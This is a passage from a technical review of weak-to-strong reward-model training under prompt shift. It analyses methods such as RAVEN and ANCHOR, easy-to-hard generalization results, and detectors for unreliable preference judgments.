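The labelers themselves never change. If θᵢ is the weight of labeler i, the loss in step 4 is

loss = θ₁C₁ + θ₂C₂ + θ₃C₃

where Cᵢ is the cross-entropy between labeler i's labels and the student's predictions, which is low when the two agree. Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 0.8. A labeler that gives A 0.9 has a cost of 0.36 on this example, and one that gives it 0.4 has a cost of 1.05. To lower the loss, training moves weight to the first labeler. Correct answers play no part in the calculation, so the same thing happens if A is wrong.

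The first phase uses only examples on which the labelers agree because the student's predictions are close to random at the start. If the labelers' weights could change then, they would favor whichever labeler happened to resemble those predictions, and learning from that labeler would make the student resemble it more. Training first on unanimous examples with fixed weights gives the student a better basis for comparing the labelers. If three labelers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 37% of pairs, and 93% of those labels are correct.

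Most of the improvement came from learning the weights, and the agreement phase helped only a little. Across the three natural image datasets, average accuracy was 49.8% with equal weights, 51.4% with learned weights alone, and 52.0% with learned weights after the agreement phase. On the satellite images, the agreement phase slightly lowered accuracy.

By the end of training, the most accurate labeler usually had the highest weight, even though RAVEN trains without gold labels. RAVEN also did slightly better on average than a student trained only on the best labeler, at 52.0% against 51.7%. On the wildlife and tissue images, though, it sometimes picked the wrong labeler. The labelers' accuracies had an average standard deviation of 8.4 points in those cases, compared with 5.2 in the successful ones, so the method was less dependable when the choice of labeler mattered more.

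RAVEN also gives each labeler a single weight for the whole dataset, so it can't rely on one labeler for medical prompts and another for legal ones. Jeon and colleagues found that different labelers did best on different parts of the wildlife data. But when they tried separate weights for every example, average accuracy fell to 50.1%, probably because there were too many weights to learn.

### When agreement means a shared mistake

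To explain why the best labeler tends to win, Jeon and colleagues assume that the labelers' combined answer is usually close to the best labeler's and that the best labeler is confident. Both assumptions can fail on unfamiliar prompts.

Suppose all three labelers favor the more complete answer, and each is right on only 30% of questions like the one about the neighbor's door. If their errors were independent, all three would agree on 37% of these pairs, but only 7% of those unanimous labels would be correct. Because their errors come from the same rule, they would agree even more often. The student would start with the wrong rule, and a fourth labeler that chose the right answers would be given less weight for disagreeing.

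More unlabeled data can't reveal such an error. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for linear students and squared error, and the main idea is simple. If labeler i's label is the true value f plus an error eᵢ, then

f + eᵢ = (f + h) + (eᵢ − h)

for any h. The labels would look exactly the same if the truth were f + h and every labeler had an extra error of −h. Differences between labelers reveal how their errors differ, but not what the errors have in common.

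The missing information can change which labeler should get more weight. Li and Cai construct two cases with two labelers each. The labels are the same in both cases, but the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. Any rule that uses only the labels gives the same weights in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one.

They also show that the most accurate labeler isn't necessarily the best teacher, because a student inherits only the errors it can represent. In one of their examples, labelers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. But Jeon and colleagues found that students of more accurate image labelers were usually more accurate, so the mismatch between labeler and student accuracy may be mild in practice.

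This suggests why prompt shift could make labels especially harmful. Random slips are hard for a student to learn, but a rule such as "prefer the more complete answer" is easy. If a labeler applies that rule where it no longer fits, the student can easily copy the resulting errors. In early experiments, Burns and colleagues found that students generalized better when the labeler's errors were harder to imitate. Nobody in these papers has measured how easy preference errors are to copy before and after a shift in prompts.

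### From helpfulness to harmlessness

Jeon and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5-0.5B reward models on preference comparisons about helpfulness. These models then labeled comparisons about harmlessness, and a Qwen2.5-7B student learned from the labels through DPO. The labeling task therefore involved a new standard as well as new prompts, as in the lock example. GPT-4o judged whether each trained model's responses were more harmless than reference responses. In a second experiment, the reward models were trained on comparisons of summaries and then labeled comparisons of how human-like replies sound.

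| GPT-4o win rate | Helpful to harmless | Summaries to human-like | Harmless to harmless (no shift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 59.82% | 57.50% | 59.82% |
| Student of one labeler | 61.38% | 67.86% | 61.49% |
| Student of three, equal weights | 62.73% | 68.09% | 61.43% |
| RAVEN | 64.04% | 70.37% | 63.60% |
| Gold-trained student | 66.98% | 83.00% | 66.98% |

In the first column, the gap between the weak model and the gold-trained student is 66.98 − 59.82 = 7.16 points. The single-labeler student closed 1.56 of them, a PGR of 21.8%, and RAVEN closed 4.22, a PGR of 58.9%. Without a shift, the single-labeler student had a PGR of 23.3%, so the shift seems to have barely lowered an ordinary student's PGR. The win rates differ by 0.11 points, or about one response in 1,000.

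The shift may still have done harm, because the shifted experiment had three times as much training data as the unshifted one, which could have hidden a loss. The weak model's win rates are also identical to two decimals whether it learned from helpfulness or harmlessness comparisons. Two differently trained models would hardly ever match that closely, so one column may reuse the other's baseline, which would make that column's PGR unreliable. The results also don't include how often the labels matched the human ones, so they don't directly measure how much the labels worsened.

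Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN improved on the best alternative by about 33%, which is the relative gain in PGR averaged over the two shifted experiments. PGR rose from 40.6% to 58.9% in the first (a 45% gain) and from 41.9% to 50.5% in the second (a 21% gain). The win rates rose by 1.3 and 2.2 points. A single win rate measured on 1,000 test prompts, as in the harmlessness experiment, has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. Comparing methods on the same prompts can reduce this error, but the table of win rates has no standard deviations. The direction is encouraging, since RAVEN came first in all three columns.

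Part of the gain might come from a different loss. Ordinary DPO has no place for labeler weights, so Jeon and colleagues changed it. Let p be the probability that the weighted labelers give to the chosen response, and let L be the logarithm of how much more probable training has made a response. The new loss is

loss = −log σ(p · L(chosen) − (1 − p) · L(rejected))

Ordinary DPO multiplies the terms for the chosen and rejected responses by the same number. In RAVEN's version, if p is 0.9, the chosen response counts nine times as much as the rejected one. Jeon and colleagues tested the parts of RAVEN separately only on images, so the effect of this change alone on preference learning is unknown.

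The weights also behave differently under this loss. Raising p changes the expression in brackets in proportion to L(chosen) + L(rejected), so training moves weight toward the more confident labelers if the two responses together have become more probable, and toward the less confident ones otherwise. The weights no longer depend on agreement with the student, as they did on images, so the explanation of why the best labeler gets the most weight doesn't directly apply.

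### Students can be sure where labelers were not

A student can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar prompt even when its labeler was unsure. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) measured the share of the student's errors in which the student was confident and the labeler was close to 50%. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, an error counts if the labeler gives the correct response a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and the student gives it less than 0.4.

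The experiments used two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and four training pipelines. Of the quantities measured, the variance of the student's scores had the strongest association with these confident errors. The labeler's training data and the pairs it labeled came from the same dataset, so the result doesn't show that unfamiliar prompts make the problem worse. It does mean a labeler's uncertainty can disappear during training, so a developer should record it before the student learns from the labels. Several papers use a weak labeler's confidence, including *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*.

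Osooli and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the student's average squared error. If W is the labeler's average squared error and D is the average squared difference between student and labeler, the student's error is at most (√W + √D)². The same reasoning gives a lower limit of (√W − √D)². If W is 0.25 and D is 0.04, for example, the student's error lies between 0.09 and 0.49. A student can improve on its labeler only by disagreeing with it, but the amount of disagreement doesn't show whether the student has corrected errors or added new ones.

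### When labeling more unfamiliar examples makes the student worse

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) asked how a shift affects labelers that have learned a shortcut. Their standard example is a classifier that recognizes cows partly by the grass behind them. Most cows stand on grass, and those that don't are the minority group. For preferences, the minority could be the pairs in which the shorter response is better.

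Let a be the minority share in the labeler's training data, b the share in the data it labels, and t the share in the test data. In the simplest case, where labels are unlimited and the student represents the groups quite differently from the labeler, the errors are proportional to

labeler: d + s(t − a)²

student: 1 + s(b − a)²

The parameter d, which is at least 2, measures how complicated the labeler's representation of the groups is, and s measures how far apart the groups are in that representation. The student has an advantage in the first term because it needs less data to learn the task. The student's second term grows as the labeler moves further from the mix of examples it learned from.

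With d = 2, s = 30, a = 0.4 and t = 0.5, the labeler's error is 2.3 units. If the data it labels has the same minority share as its training data, the student's error is 1.0. If the share is 0.1 instead, the student's error is 3.7. More labels would not help, since the formula already assumes an unlimited supply.

The theory also predicts that if a labeler has seen very few minority examples, having it label a balanced set can make the student worse. Liu and colleagues confirmed this on four image datasets with several pairs of pretrained networks. When labelers had learned from data with 0% to 5% minority examples, the students' advantage over them shrank as the minority share of the newly labeled data rose toward 50%. When labelers had learned from balanced data, labeling more minority examples helped.

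Their remedy is to train the student once, select the examples on which it is most confident, and retrain it on those with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, by a relative 4% to 12% depending on the dataset, and also improved accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy. When the labeler had seen few minority examples, the confident subset contained fewer of them than the full set, so the method works partly by discarding labels that are likely to be wrong. For preferences, this could mean discarding most of the unfamiliar prompts and hoping that the student generalizes from the rest.

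These results come from image networks in which only the last layer was trained. Still, they give developers a reason to compare students trained with and without the weak labels for a new kind of prompt before adding thousands of those labels.

*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) uses the teacher to estimate the student's remaining errors instead of having the student copy the teacher's labels. The paper's theory shows that these two approaches handle a teacher's bias in fundamentally different ways. The theory covers students that may be simpler than their teachers and only partly addresses shifted inputs, so it is unclear how much of it applies to strong students.

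### Can stable cues show that labels will transfer?

*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies supervision drift, in which the relationship between inputs and indirect labels changes with the setting. The experiments used gene activity in human cells and simple prediction models, not language models or strong students. The rank correlation between a linear model's predictions and the labels was 0.44 on familiar data, 0.40 on a different cell line, and 0.01 when the measurements came from day 7 instead of day 2.

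The researchers suggest comparing how strongly each input feature correlates with the labels in different settings. The correlation for gene activity was −0.47 on day 2 and about zero on day 7, which suggested that the model would not transfer between days. But the label was the day 7 response minus the day 2 response, so the subtraction may partly explain the negative correlation with the day 2 measurements. When they rebuilt the labels from separate data, transfer between cell lines also failed. The contrast between changing the cell line and changing the day is therefore weak evidence.

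A similar check for preference labels would compare how often the longer response wins on familiar and new prompts. An unchanged rate wouldn't show that the labels are still reliable, because a labeler that always picks the longer response would produce the same rate on both, even if length no longer indicated quality on the new prompts.

### A few gold labels from the new prompts

A small set of gold labels can supply information that the weak labels lack. With three labelers whose weights add up to one, only two weights need to be estimated. Li and Cai show that the expected loss from imperfect weights is then at most 2v/n, where n is the number of gold labels and v is an upper limit on the average squared label. If labels are coded as 0 and 1, v is at most 1, so 200 gold labels keep this loss to at most 0.01 in squared error. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the student's representation,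 but it covers only linear students. For other students, a developer can still train with a few different weightings and compare the results on the gold labels.

The gold labels must come from the new prompts, and a random sample can miss rare kinds. If one kind makes up 1% of the prompts, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of it. Sampling a fixed number from each kind avoids this. If gold labels are plentiful, training on them directly may be better. In Li and Cai's analysis, weak labels have the advantage only when gold labels are scarce relative to the complexity of the task and some combination of the labelers captures most of what the student needs to learn.

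## When weak labels from familiar prompts are used elsewhere

A developer can limit a weak labeler to the kind of prompt it learned from. The labels are then as good as that labeler can make them, but the reward model trained on them may score other kinds of prompts poorly. Jeon and colleagues studied labelers that judge unfamiliar data. Le and colleagues studied the case where the labeler judges familiar data and only the student model is applied to unfamiliar data.

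### Six datasets and 24 transfers

Le and colleagues used three helpfulness datasets (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Within each dataset, they followed the setup of Burns and colleagues, with a small reward model as the labeler and a large one as the student. They tested both models on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in the category, which neither model saw during training.

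The small model had 1 billion parameters in the Llama family and 1.7 billion in the Qwen family, and the large model had 8 billion in both. This gives 12 students and 24 transfers from a source dataset to a target dataset. A student trained on the weak labels with no extra technique is called naive.

The paper reports three measures, all based on the student's accuracy minus the labeler's:

gain at home = student − labeler, on the source dataset

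gain elsewhere = student − labeler, on the target dataset

net transfer = gain elsewhere − loss at home

The loss at home is how many points lower the student scores than the labeler on the source dataset, or zero if the student scores at least as well. The table shows results for the Llama models with HelpSteer3 as the source dataset.

| Test pairs from | Labeler | Naive student | Large model, gold labels from HelpSteer3 | Large model, gold labels from the test dataset |
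|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.03% | 75.74% | 79.34% | 79.34% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 52.96% | 54.42% | 60.98% | 72.64% |
| UltraFeedback | 63.89% | 68.69% | 73.50% | 77.31% |

The student gains 1.71 points (75.74 − 74.03) on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts, it gains 1.46 points on Anthropic Helpful and 4.80 on UltraFeedback. Because it lost nothing on familiar prompts, its net transfer to each of these two datasets equals its gain there.

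The penalty matters for SEAM, a method in which the large model writes reasons based on general principles and the small model chooses the final label. In the same setting, the SEAM student beat the labeler by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but lost 15.67 points on the familiar prompts, for a net transfer of −5.72. For a developer who plans to use the reward model only on the new prompts, the gain on those prompts matters and the penalty does not.

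### Better than the labeler but far below the ceiling

Le and colleagues conclude that existing weak-to-strong methods are fragile when the dataset changes. In their results, however, the naive student's average gain over its labeler was larger on unfamiliar datasets than on the familiar one. In the 24 transfers to unfamiliar datasets, the student beat the labeler in 22, tied in one, and lost in one by 0.04 points, for an average gain of 2.4 points. On the familiar dataset, it beat the labeler in 9 of 12 cases, for an average gain of 1.2 points.

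Some of these gains are too small to trust, though 19 of the 22 exceed one point. With 915 to 2,332 test pairs per dataset, each accuracy usually has a sampling error of roughly 1 to 1.5 points. The paper also reports standard deviations over three random seeds, but about 40% of the 216 figures are either 0.72 or 0.77, and none exceeds 0.77. Three independent runs would be very unlikely to produce that pattern, so it is safer to estimate the noise from the size of the test sets.

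The student can be more accurate than its labeler on a new dataset and still perform poorly, because the labeler also gets much worse there. In the table, the labeler falls from 74% on HelpSteer3 to 53% on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than chance. The student scores a point and a half higher, while a model of the same size trained on Anthropic Helpful's gold labels reaches almost 73%.

Over all 24 transfers, the labeler averaged 8.8 points below a model trained on the target dataset, and the naive student averaged 6.4 points below it, closing about 28% of the gap. "Fragile" is a fair description relative to what the large model could do with the right training data, but not relative to the labeler. A reward model's accuracy on new prompts matters more than either comparison when deciding whether to use it there.

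### Most of the gap remains with gold labels

The paper uses the word "ceiling" for two different models. In the main table of accuracies, it is a large model trained on gold labels from the source dataset. In the analysis of the gap, it is a large model trained on gold labels from the target dataset. Using both, Le and colleagues split the gap on unfamiliar data into two parts:

gap = (target-trained − source-trained) + (source-trained − student)

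Both models in the first bracket learned from gold labels, so it measures the loss from training on the wrong dataset. The second bracket measures the loss from replacing gold labels with weak ones. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, 11.66 points of the 18.22-point gap come from the dataset and 6.56 from the labels.

On average, the labels matter much less than that. The first row below is from the paper, and the others follow from its accuracy figures.

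| Transfers | Gap | From the change of dataset | From weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| Helpfulness (12) | 9.74 | 8.44 | 1.30 |
| Harmlessness (12) | 3.01 | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| All except those to PKU-SafeRLHF (20) | 8.48 | 7.41 | 1.07 |

About 82% of the average gap would have remained if the student had learned from gold labels. In 9 of the 24 transfers, the student trained on weak labels did better than the model trained on gold labels from the same source. A developer who pays experts to relabel the familiar prompts can therefore expect to gain about one point on the unfamiliar ones, although the gain can be larger, as in the HelpSteer3 example.

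The last row is there because models trained on a different dataset can beat the ceiling for PKU-SafeRLHF. The large Llama model scored 89.28% on that dataset's test pairs after training on its gold labels, and 96.48% after training on RAIL's. Even the small labeler trained on RAIL scored 93.62%. All four transfers to PKU-SafeRLHF therefore have a negative gap, which pulls the average down. The paper doesn't explain why training on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels gives a lower score on its test pairs than training on RAIL's.

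The choice of source dataset matters a lot. Each target has two sources, and the naive student trained on the better source beat the one trained on the worse source by 4.3 points on average. On Anthropic Harmless, for example, the Llama student scored 71.06% after training on RAIL and 64.23% after training on PKU-SafeRLHF, even though PKU-SafeRLHF had more than three times as many training pairs. If several labeled datasets are available, it is worth training a student on each and comparing them on a few hundred gold-labeled pairs from the target.

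### Keeping the student close to the pretrained model

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset overwrites general features that the large model acquired in pretraining. Their method, ANCHOR (Representation Anchoring), tries to protect those features. While the student trains, a frozen copy of the pretrained model reads the same prompts and responses. ANCHOR compares the two models' hidden states, which are the vectors that represent each token inside the network, and penalizes the student for moving away:

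D = average of (student's value − frozen copy's value)²

loss = preference loss + λ · [D(response A) + D(response B)]

D is the squared difference averaged over the response's tokens and each vector's entries. For a one-token response with a two-entry vector, a student at (3, 1) and a frozen copy at (1, 1) give D = (4 + 0) / 2 = 2. Le and colleagues set λ to 0.0001, so a D of 100 for each of the two responses adds 0.02 to the loss, compared with a preference loss of about 0.69 for a prediction of 50%.

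The default version compares hidden states only in the final layer, where the model computes the reward. Training takes about 14% longer, and the developer discards the frozen copy afterwards. Unlike domain-invariant training, which needs examples from more than one domain, ANCHOR uses only the source dataset. The penalty therefore acts only on responses to familiar prompts, so any protection for unfamiliar prompts is indirect.

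ANCHOR reduced the average gap on unfamiliar datasets from 6.37 to 5.45 points. It also raised accuracy on familiar datasets by an average of 1.12 points, so it may improve training on noisy labels in general rather than address distribution shift specifically. The paper attributes 0.23 points of ANCHOR's remaining gap to weak labels, compared with 1.15 for the naive student. But this calculation compares an anchored student with a gold-trained model without anchoring. Anchoring might improve the gold-trained model too, and the paper doesn't report that test.

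The paper also reports that ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods: 10 of 12 for the gain at home, 13 of 24 for the gain elsewhere, and 18 of 24 for net transfer. Net transfer often repeats the gain elsewhere, so the 60 comparisons are not independent. A few entries differ between the summary table and the full table of accuracies. In the full table, ANCHOR had the highest accuracy in 11 of the 24 transfers.

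Le and colleagues tested whether several simpler methods could do the same for the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3. These included early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out source pairs is highest; L2-SP, which penalizes changes to the model's weights instead of its hidden states; and the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues introduced.

| Method | Gain at home | Gain on Anthropic Helpful | Gain on UltraFeedback |
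|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| L2-SP | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Confidence loss | −2.12 | 8.06 | 7.64 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Early stopping provides almost 40% of ANCHOR's average improvement over the naive student on the two new datasets, with no extra compute. L2-SP does better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback, and the confidence loss almost matches ANCHOR on both new datasets but does worse on the original one. This setting also favors ANCHOR, because Le and colleagues chose λ here, using HelpSteer3 validation data, and because weak labels did the most damage here, leaving more to recover. ANCHOR's gain over the naive student on the new datasets averages 4.9 points in this setting, more than five times its average over all 24 transfers.

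Early stopping isn't dependable either. For the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3, it gave worse results than naive training did on all three test sets.

To test whether ANCHOR works for the proposed reason, Le and colleagues froze the trained Llama models and fitted a linear classifier to their hidden states, using gold labels from HelpSteer3. On Anthropic Helpful, the classifier reached 59.95% with ANCHOR's hidden states and 55.06% with the naive student's. On UltraFeedback, the difference was less than a point. ANCHOR's hidden states thus contain somewhat more usable information about preferences. But staying close to the pretrained model isn't sufficient, since the strongest penalty kept the student closest and gave the worst results of the three strengths tested. The weakest penalty gave the best results, so an even weaker one might do better.

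A small practical test gave a similar result. The Llama reward models had to pick the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts, where random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The naive student trained on HelpSteer3 succeeded 45.2% of the time, and ANCHOR raised this to 48.9%. A naive student trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 53.6%.

### Prompt shift or a different standard

ANCHOR failed clearly in one case. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.82% on Anthropic Helpful, which is 2.61 points below its labeler and also below the naive student. Changing the penalty's strength or the layer it applied to didn't help. Gold labels from HelpSteer3 would not have solved the problem, because the large model trained on them scored 58.40%, about a point below the small labeler.

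The large Qwen model evidently could judge these pairs better. The SEAM student, which was trained on labels that drew on the large model's principles, scored 67.63% on them, though it lost more than 11 points on the familiar prompts. Training on HelpSteer3 labels seems to have made the model agree less often with Anthropic Helpful's labelers. It may have learned a shortcut that fails on the new prompts, or it may have learned HelpSteer3's standard correctly while Anthropic's labelers applied a different one.

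The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the prompts, responses and labeling rules all change together. In the harmlessness datasets, for example, PKU-SafeRLHF's labels favor the safer response, while RAIL's labels combine several criteria for responsible AI. A model that had learned one dataset's standard perfectly would still disagree with some of the other's labels. The decomposition's 5.22 points include that disagreement. Using gold labels doesn't remove it, because each dataset's gold labels follow its own rules.

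A relabeling test could separate differences in labeling standards from failures to generalize to unfamiliar prompts. The developer would give a few hundred pairs from the target dataset to the source dataset's labelers, with the source dataset's instructions. Suppose the new labels match the target dataset's labels on 80% of pairs. A student that had learned the source standard perfectly would then score 80% on the target labels, and the missing 20 points would come from the difference in standards. If the actual student agreed with the new labels on only 65% of pairs, the other 35 points would be a failure to apply the source standard to new material. None of the six datasets includes such labels.

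### When only easy prompts have labels

Public datasets differ mostly because of how people happened to collect them. Developers may also introduce a shift deliberately when labelers can judge easy prompts reliably but not hard ones. They train on the easy prompts and hope that the model also learns to handle the hard ones, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalization. This approach avoids the mistakes that labelers would make on hard prompts, but it means the model is used on prompts that differ from those it was trained on.

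Early results were encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained language models to answer questions and measured the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

SGR is the gain in accuracy on hard questions from training on easy questions, divided by the gain from training on hard ones. Both gains are measured against a model trained on neither. If the untrained model scores 50%, the hard-trained one 60% and the easy-trained one 58%, SGR is 80%. On four datasets, from third-grade science to college-level science and math, SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question. They also found signs that performance declines when the test questions are much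 harder than the training questions.

Those models answered questions and did not judge answers. The main early evidence for reward models comes from Sun, Yu and colleagues' *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). They argued that checking a solution is easier than writing one, so a judge should transfer to harder problems better than a solver does. They trained reward models on competition math problems of levels 1 to 3 and applied them to levels 4 and 5. The best reward models judged both the individual steps of a solution and its final answer.

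The reward models were useful for choosing among many solutions. Sun and colleagues sampled solutions to each problem, added up the reward scores behind each final answer, and picked the answer with the highest total. This beat a simple majority vote, by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones. The totals also depend on how many solutions share an answer, so a common answer has an advantage even if the scores are poor. Results were worse when they took the single solution with the highest score.

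The evidence for training a policy with such a reward model is much weaker. The table shows accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter math model. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and iterative DPO repeats DPO on new solutions the model writes.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| PPO on easy problems with known answers | 50.8% | 15.3% |
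| PPO on all problems, with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Iterative DPO on easy problems, with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Iterative DPO on all problems | 49.6% | 10.7% |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that overall accuracy reached 34.0%, above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all levels. Almost all of the gain came from easy problems. The reported averages imply about 262 hard test problems, so 16.0% is 42 correct answers and 15.3% is 40. Adding hard problems to iterative DPO, with only the reward model to score the answers, reduced the number of correct answers from 42 to 28. A reward model trained on easy prompts may be good enough to pick from a set of solutions but still be unsafe to use as a training target on hard prompts.

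The result was similar for programming. A reward model trained on introductory problems chose among 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. On interview-level problems, the average share of tests passed rose from 14.5% to 25.8%. On the 100 competition problems, it rose from 4.4% to 10.0%, but the number of problems fully solved rose only from zero to three.

### Later tests with finer steps in difficulty

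In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) argue that the early results were too optimistic. They used a method from educational testing to estimate each question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, then divided each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels. When they trained a model on one level and tested it on the others, gains were largest on neighboring levels and shrank with distance, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. Both results held from easy to hard and from hard to easy.

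The two results conflict less than they seem. Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compared easy training with no training. If hard examples add one point and easy examples add 0.8, easy training achieves 80% of the gain from hard training, but its gain over no training looks negligible. Kordi and colleagues also started from models that already had instruction training, which left less ability for any examples to bring out. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on any difficulty level made almost no difference to results at any other. Some levels also have few questions, such as those in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles with about 75 questions per level, so a change of several points there could be chance.

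They also found that measures of difficulty for people, such as school grade or expert rating, correlated little with difficulty for models. If a developer labels only the easy prompts that people can label reliably, these may therefore still include many that are hard for models, and the gap in difficulty between training and use may be smaller for the model than labelers think. The developer can check this by measuring how often the model answers the labeled prompts correctly before it is trained on them.

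These tests again had models answer questions, and models that judge answers may fail differently. *Variation in Verification* (2025) examined language models that decide whether a solution is correct. On harder problems, they accepted fewer of the correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. The models tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the model's own answer included a mistake.

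Even a judge with constant error rates becomes less reliable on hard prompts, because fewer of the responses are correct. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. If 54% of solutions are correct, as on the easy math problems above, 84% of the accepted ones are correct. If only 16% of solutions are correct, that figure falls to 46%, so the policy is rewarded mostly for wrong solutions. If the judge also accepts only 60% of correct solutions on the hard problems, the figure falls to 36%.

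Sun and colleagues also worked only with math and programming problems, which have checkable answers. Their success is weak evidence that a reward model will be reliable on hard requests for advice, which have no final answer to check a judgment against.

### When nobody can grade the hard prompts

All these experiments had gold labels for the hard prompts, but a developer relying on this kind of transfer would not have those labels. A reward model could then follow the wrong cue without anyone noticing.

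Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this danger in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They fitted a linear classifier to a language model's hidden states, using true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to identify which of two solutions to a math word problem was correct. In some versions, they gave one solution, chosen at random, a feature unrelated to correctness, such as extra punctuation or a remark that a character agrees with it. These features lowered accuracy, most of all when they were conspicuous to the model.

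Another challenge mixed math solutions with political claims that have no correct answer, to test whether the classifier would be confident about the math and unsure about the politics. No method tested was reliable on these challenges. Combining the easy labels with methods that look for structure in the unlabeled hard examples helped only partly. The test is severe because comparing two numbers is very different from checking a multistep solution, and a reward model trained on more varied labels might do better. But the added features resemble the shortcuts that reward models learn from ordinary preference data.

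Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that nobody can directly measure transfer to a task whose results nobody can evaluate. They see two ways forward: understanding generalization well enough to predict it, or making people better at judging the hard task, for example by breaking it into parts. They are less worried about the ordinary shift between training and deployment, because a developer can keep training on data from deployment. This works only if someone can label the new data.

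A developer can test the transfer on tasks where answers are available. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts find easy to judge and other people find hard. People without medical training could label simple health questions, and doctors could then grade the reward model on difficult ones. Clymer and colleagues had earlier proposed a broader version, in which researchers try a method on many loosely similar shifts. If a method fails such a test, there is strong reason not to rely on it where nobody can check it. Success is weaker evidence, because a reward model can do very well in one direction and much worse in the other, as the transfers between RAIL and PKU-SafeRLHF show.

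## Detecting judgments that should not be trusted

A developer without gold labels for a new kind of prompt can still look for signs that a judgment is unreliable. A detector scores each comparison, and the developer distrusts those that score above a threshold. Most detectors measure how unusual the input is or how unsure the model is, rather than whether the judgment is wrong.

### Unusual prompts and wrong judgments

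A reward model can judge an unusual prompt correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. Suppose a user asks in Swahili how to get wine out of a carpet, and one answer is sensible while the other breaks off after four words. Almost any reward model will pick the sensible answer, even if the prompt is unlike anything in its training data. Now suppose the user asks the same question in English, and one answer gives two correct steps while the other gives nine, including chlorine bleach, which damages wool. A reward model that favors length will pick the longer answer, even though nothing about this case is unusual.

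Detecting out-of-distribution prompts can do little to identify wrong judgments. In a 2023 translation experiment, LeVine and colleagues found that reward model accuracy was 72.3% on English pairs and 70.3% when only the prompts were translated. With 1,000 pairs of each type, a detector that flagged every translated prompt and no English ones would catch 297 of the 574 errors, or 52%. It would also flag 703 correct judgments and miss all 277 errors on the English pairs. Flagging half of the comparisons at random would catch about 50% of the errors.

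Detecting unfamiliar prompts catches a larger share of errors when accuracy drops further on those prompts. Suppose accuracy were 90% on 1,000 familiar prompts and 55% on 1,000 unfamiliar ones. A detector that flagged all the unfamiliar prompts and none of the familiar ones would catch 450 of the 550 errors, or 82%. But a developer without gold labels doesn't know how large the drop is.

A model can predict 50% because it had too little relevant training data (epistemic uncertainty) or because the labels themselves are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty), as with two equally friendly replies to "Hello". More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more data of the same kind won't remove aleatoric uncertainty.

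The available detectors depend on how much access the developer has:

| Access | Detectors |
|---|---|
| Scores from one reward model | Score gap, energy score |
| Scores from several reward models | Disagreement |
| Hidden states of the reward model | Bayesian last layer, distance from labeled examples |
| Ability to train the reward model | Predicted variance |
| Confidence of a weak labeler and its student | Pairs where only the student is sure |

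### Using the scores of one reward model

The simplest way to detect an unreliable judgment is to look for a small gap between the two responses' scores, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a probability near 50%. This method fails when a reward model scores the worse response much higher, as the one in the translation experiment often did on translated responses.

LeVine and colleagues therefore tried the energy score, which other researchers had developed for classifiers:

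energy = −log[exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

The energy is high when both scores are low. It is −2.31 for scores of 2 and 1, and 0.69 for scores of −1 and −2. The second pair therefore counts as less familiar, although the Bradley-Terry probability is 73% in both cases. The idea comes from classifiers. Training raises a classifier's output for a class on inputs that resemble that class, so if every output is low, the input probably resembles none of the training data.

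That reasoning applies only partly to reward models. The preference loss constrains the difference between two scores but not their absolute level, so the energy depends on a level that training barely controls. Low scores can also mean that both responses are bad, so two rude replies to a common question could look unfamiliar.

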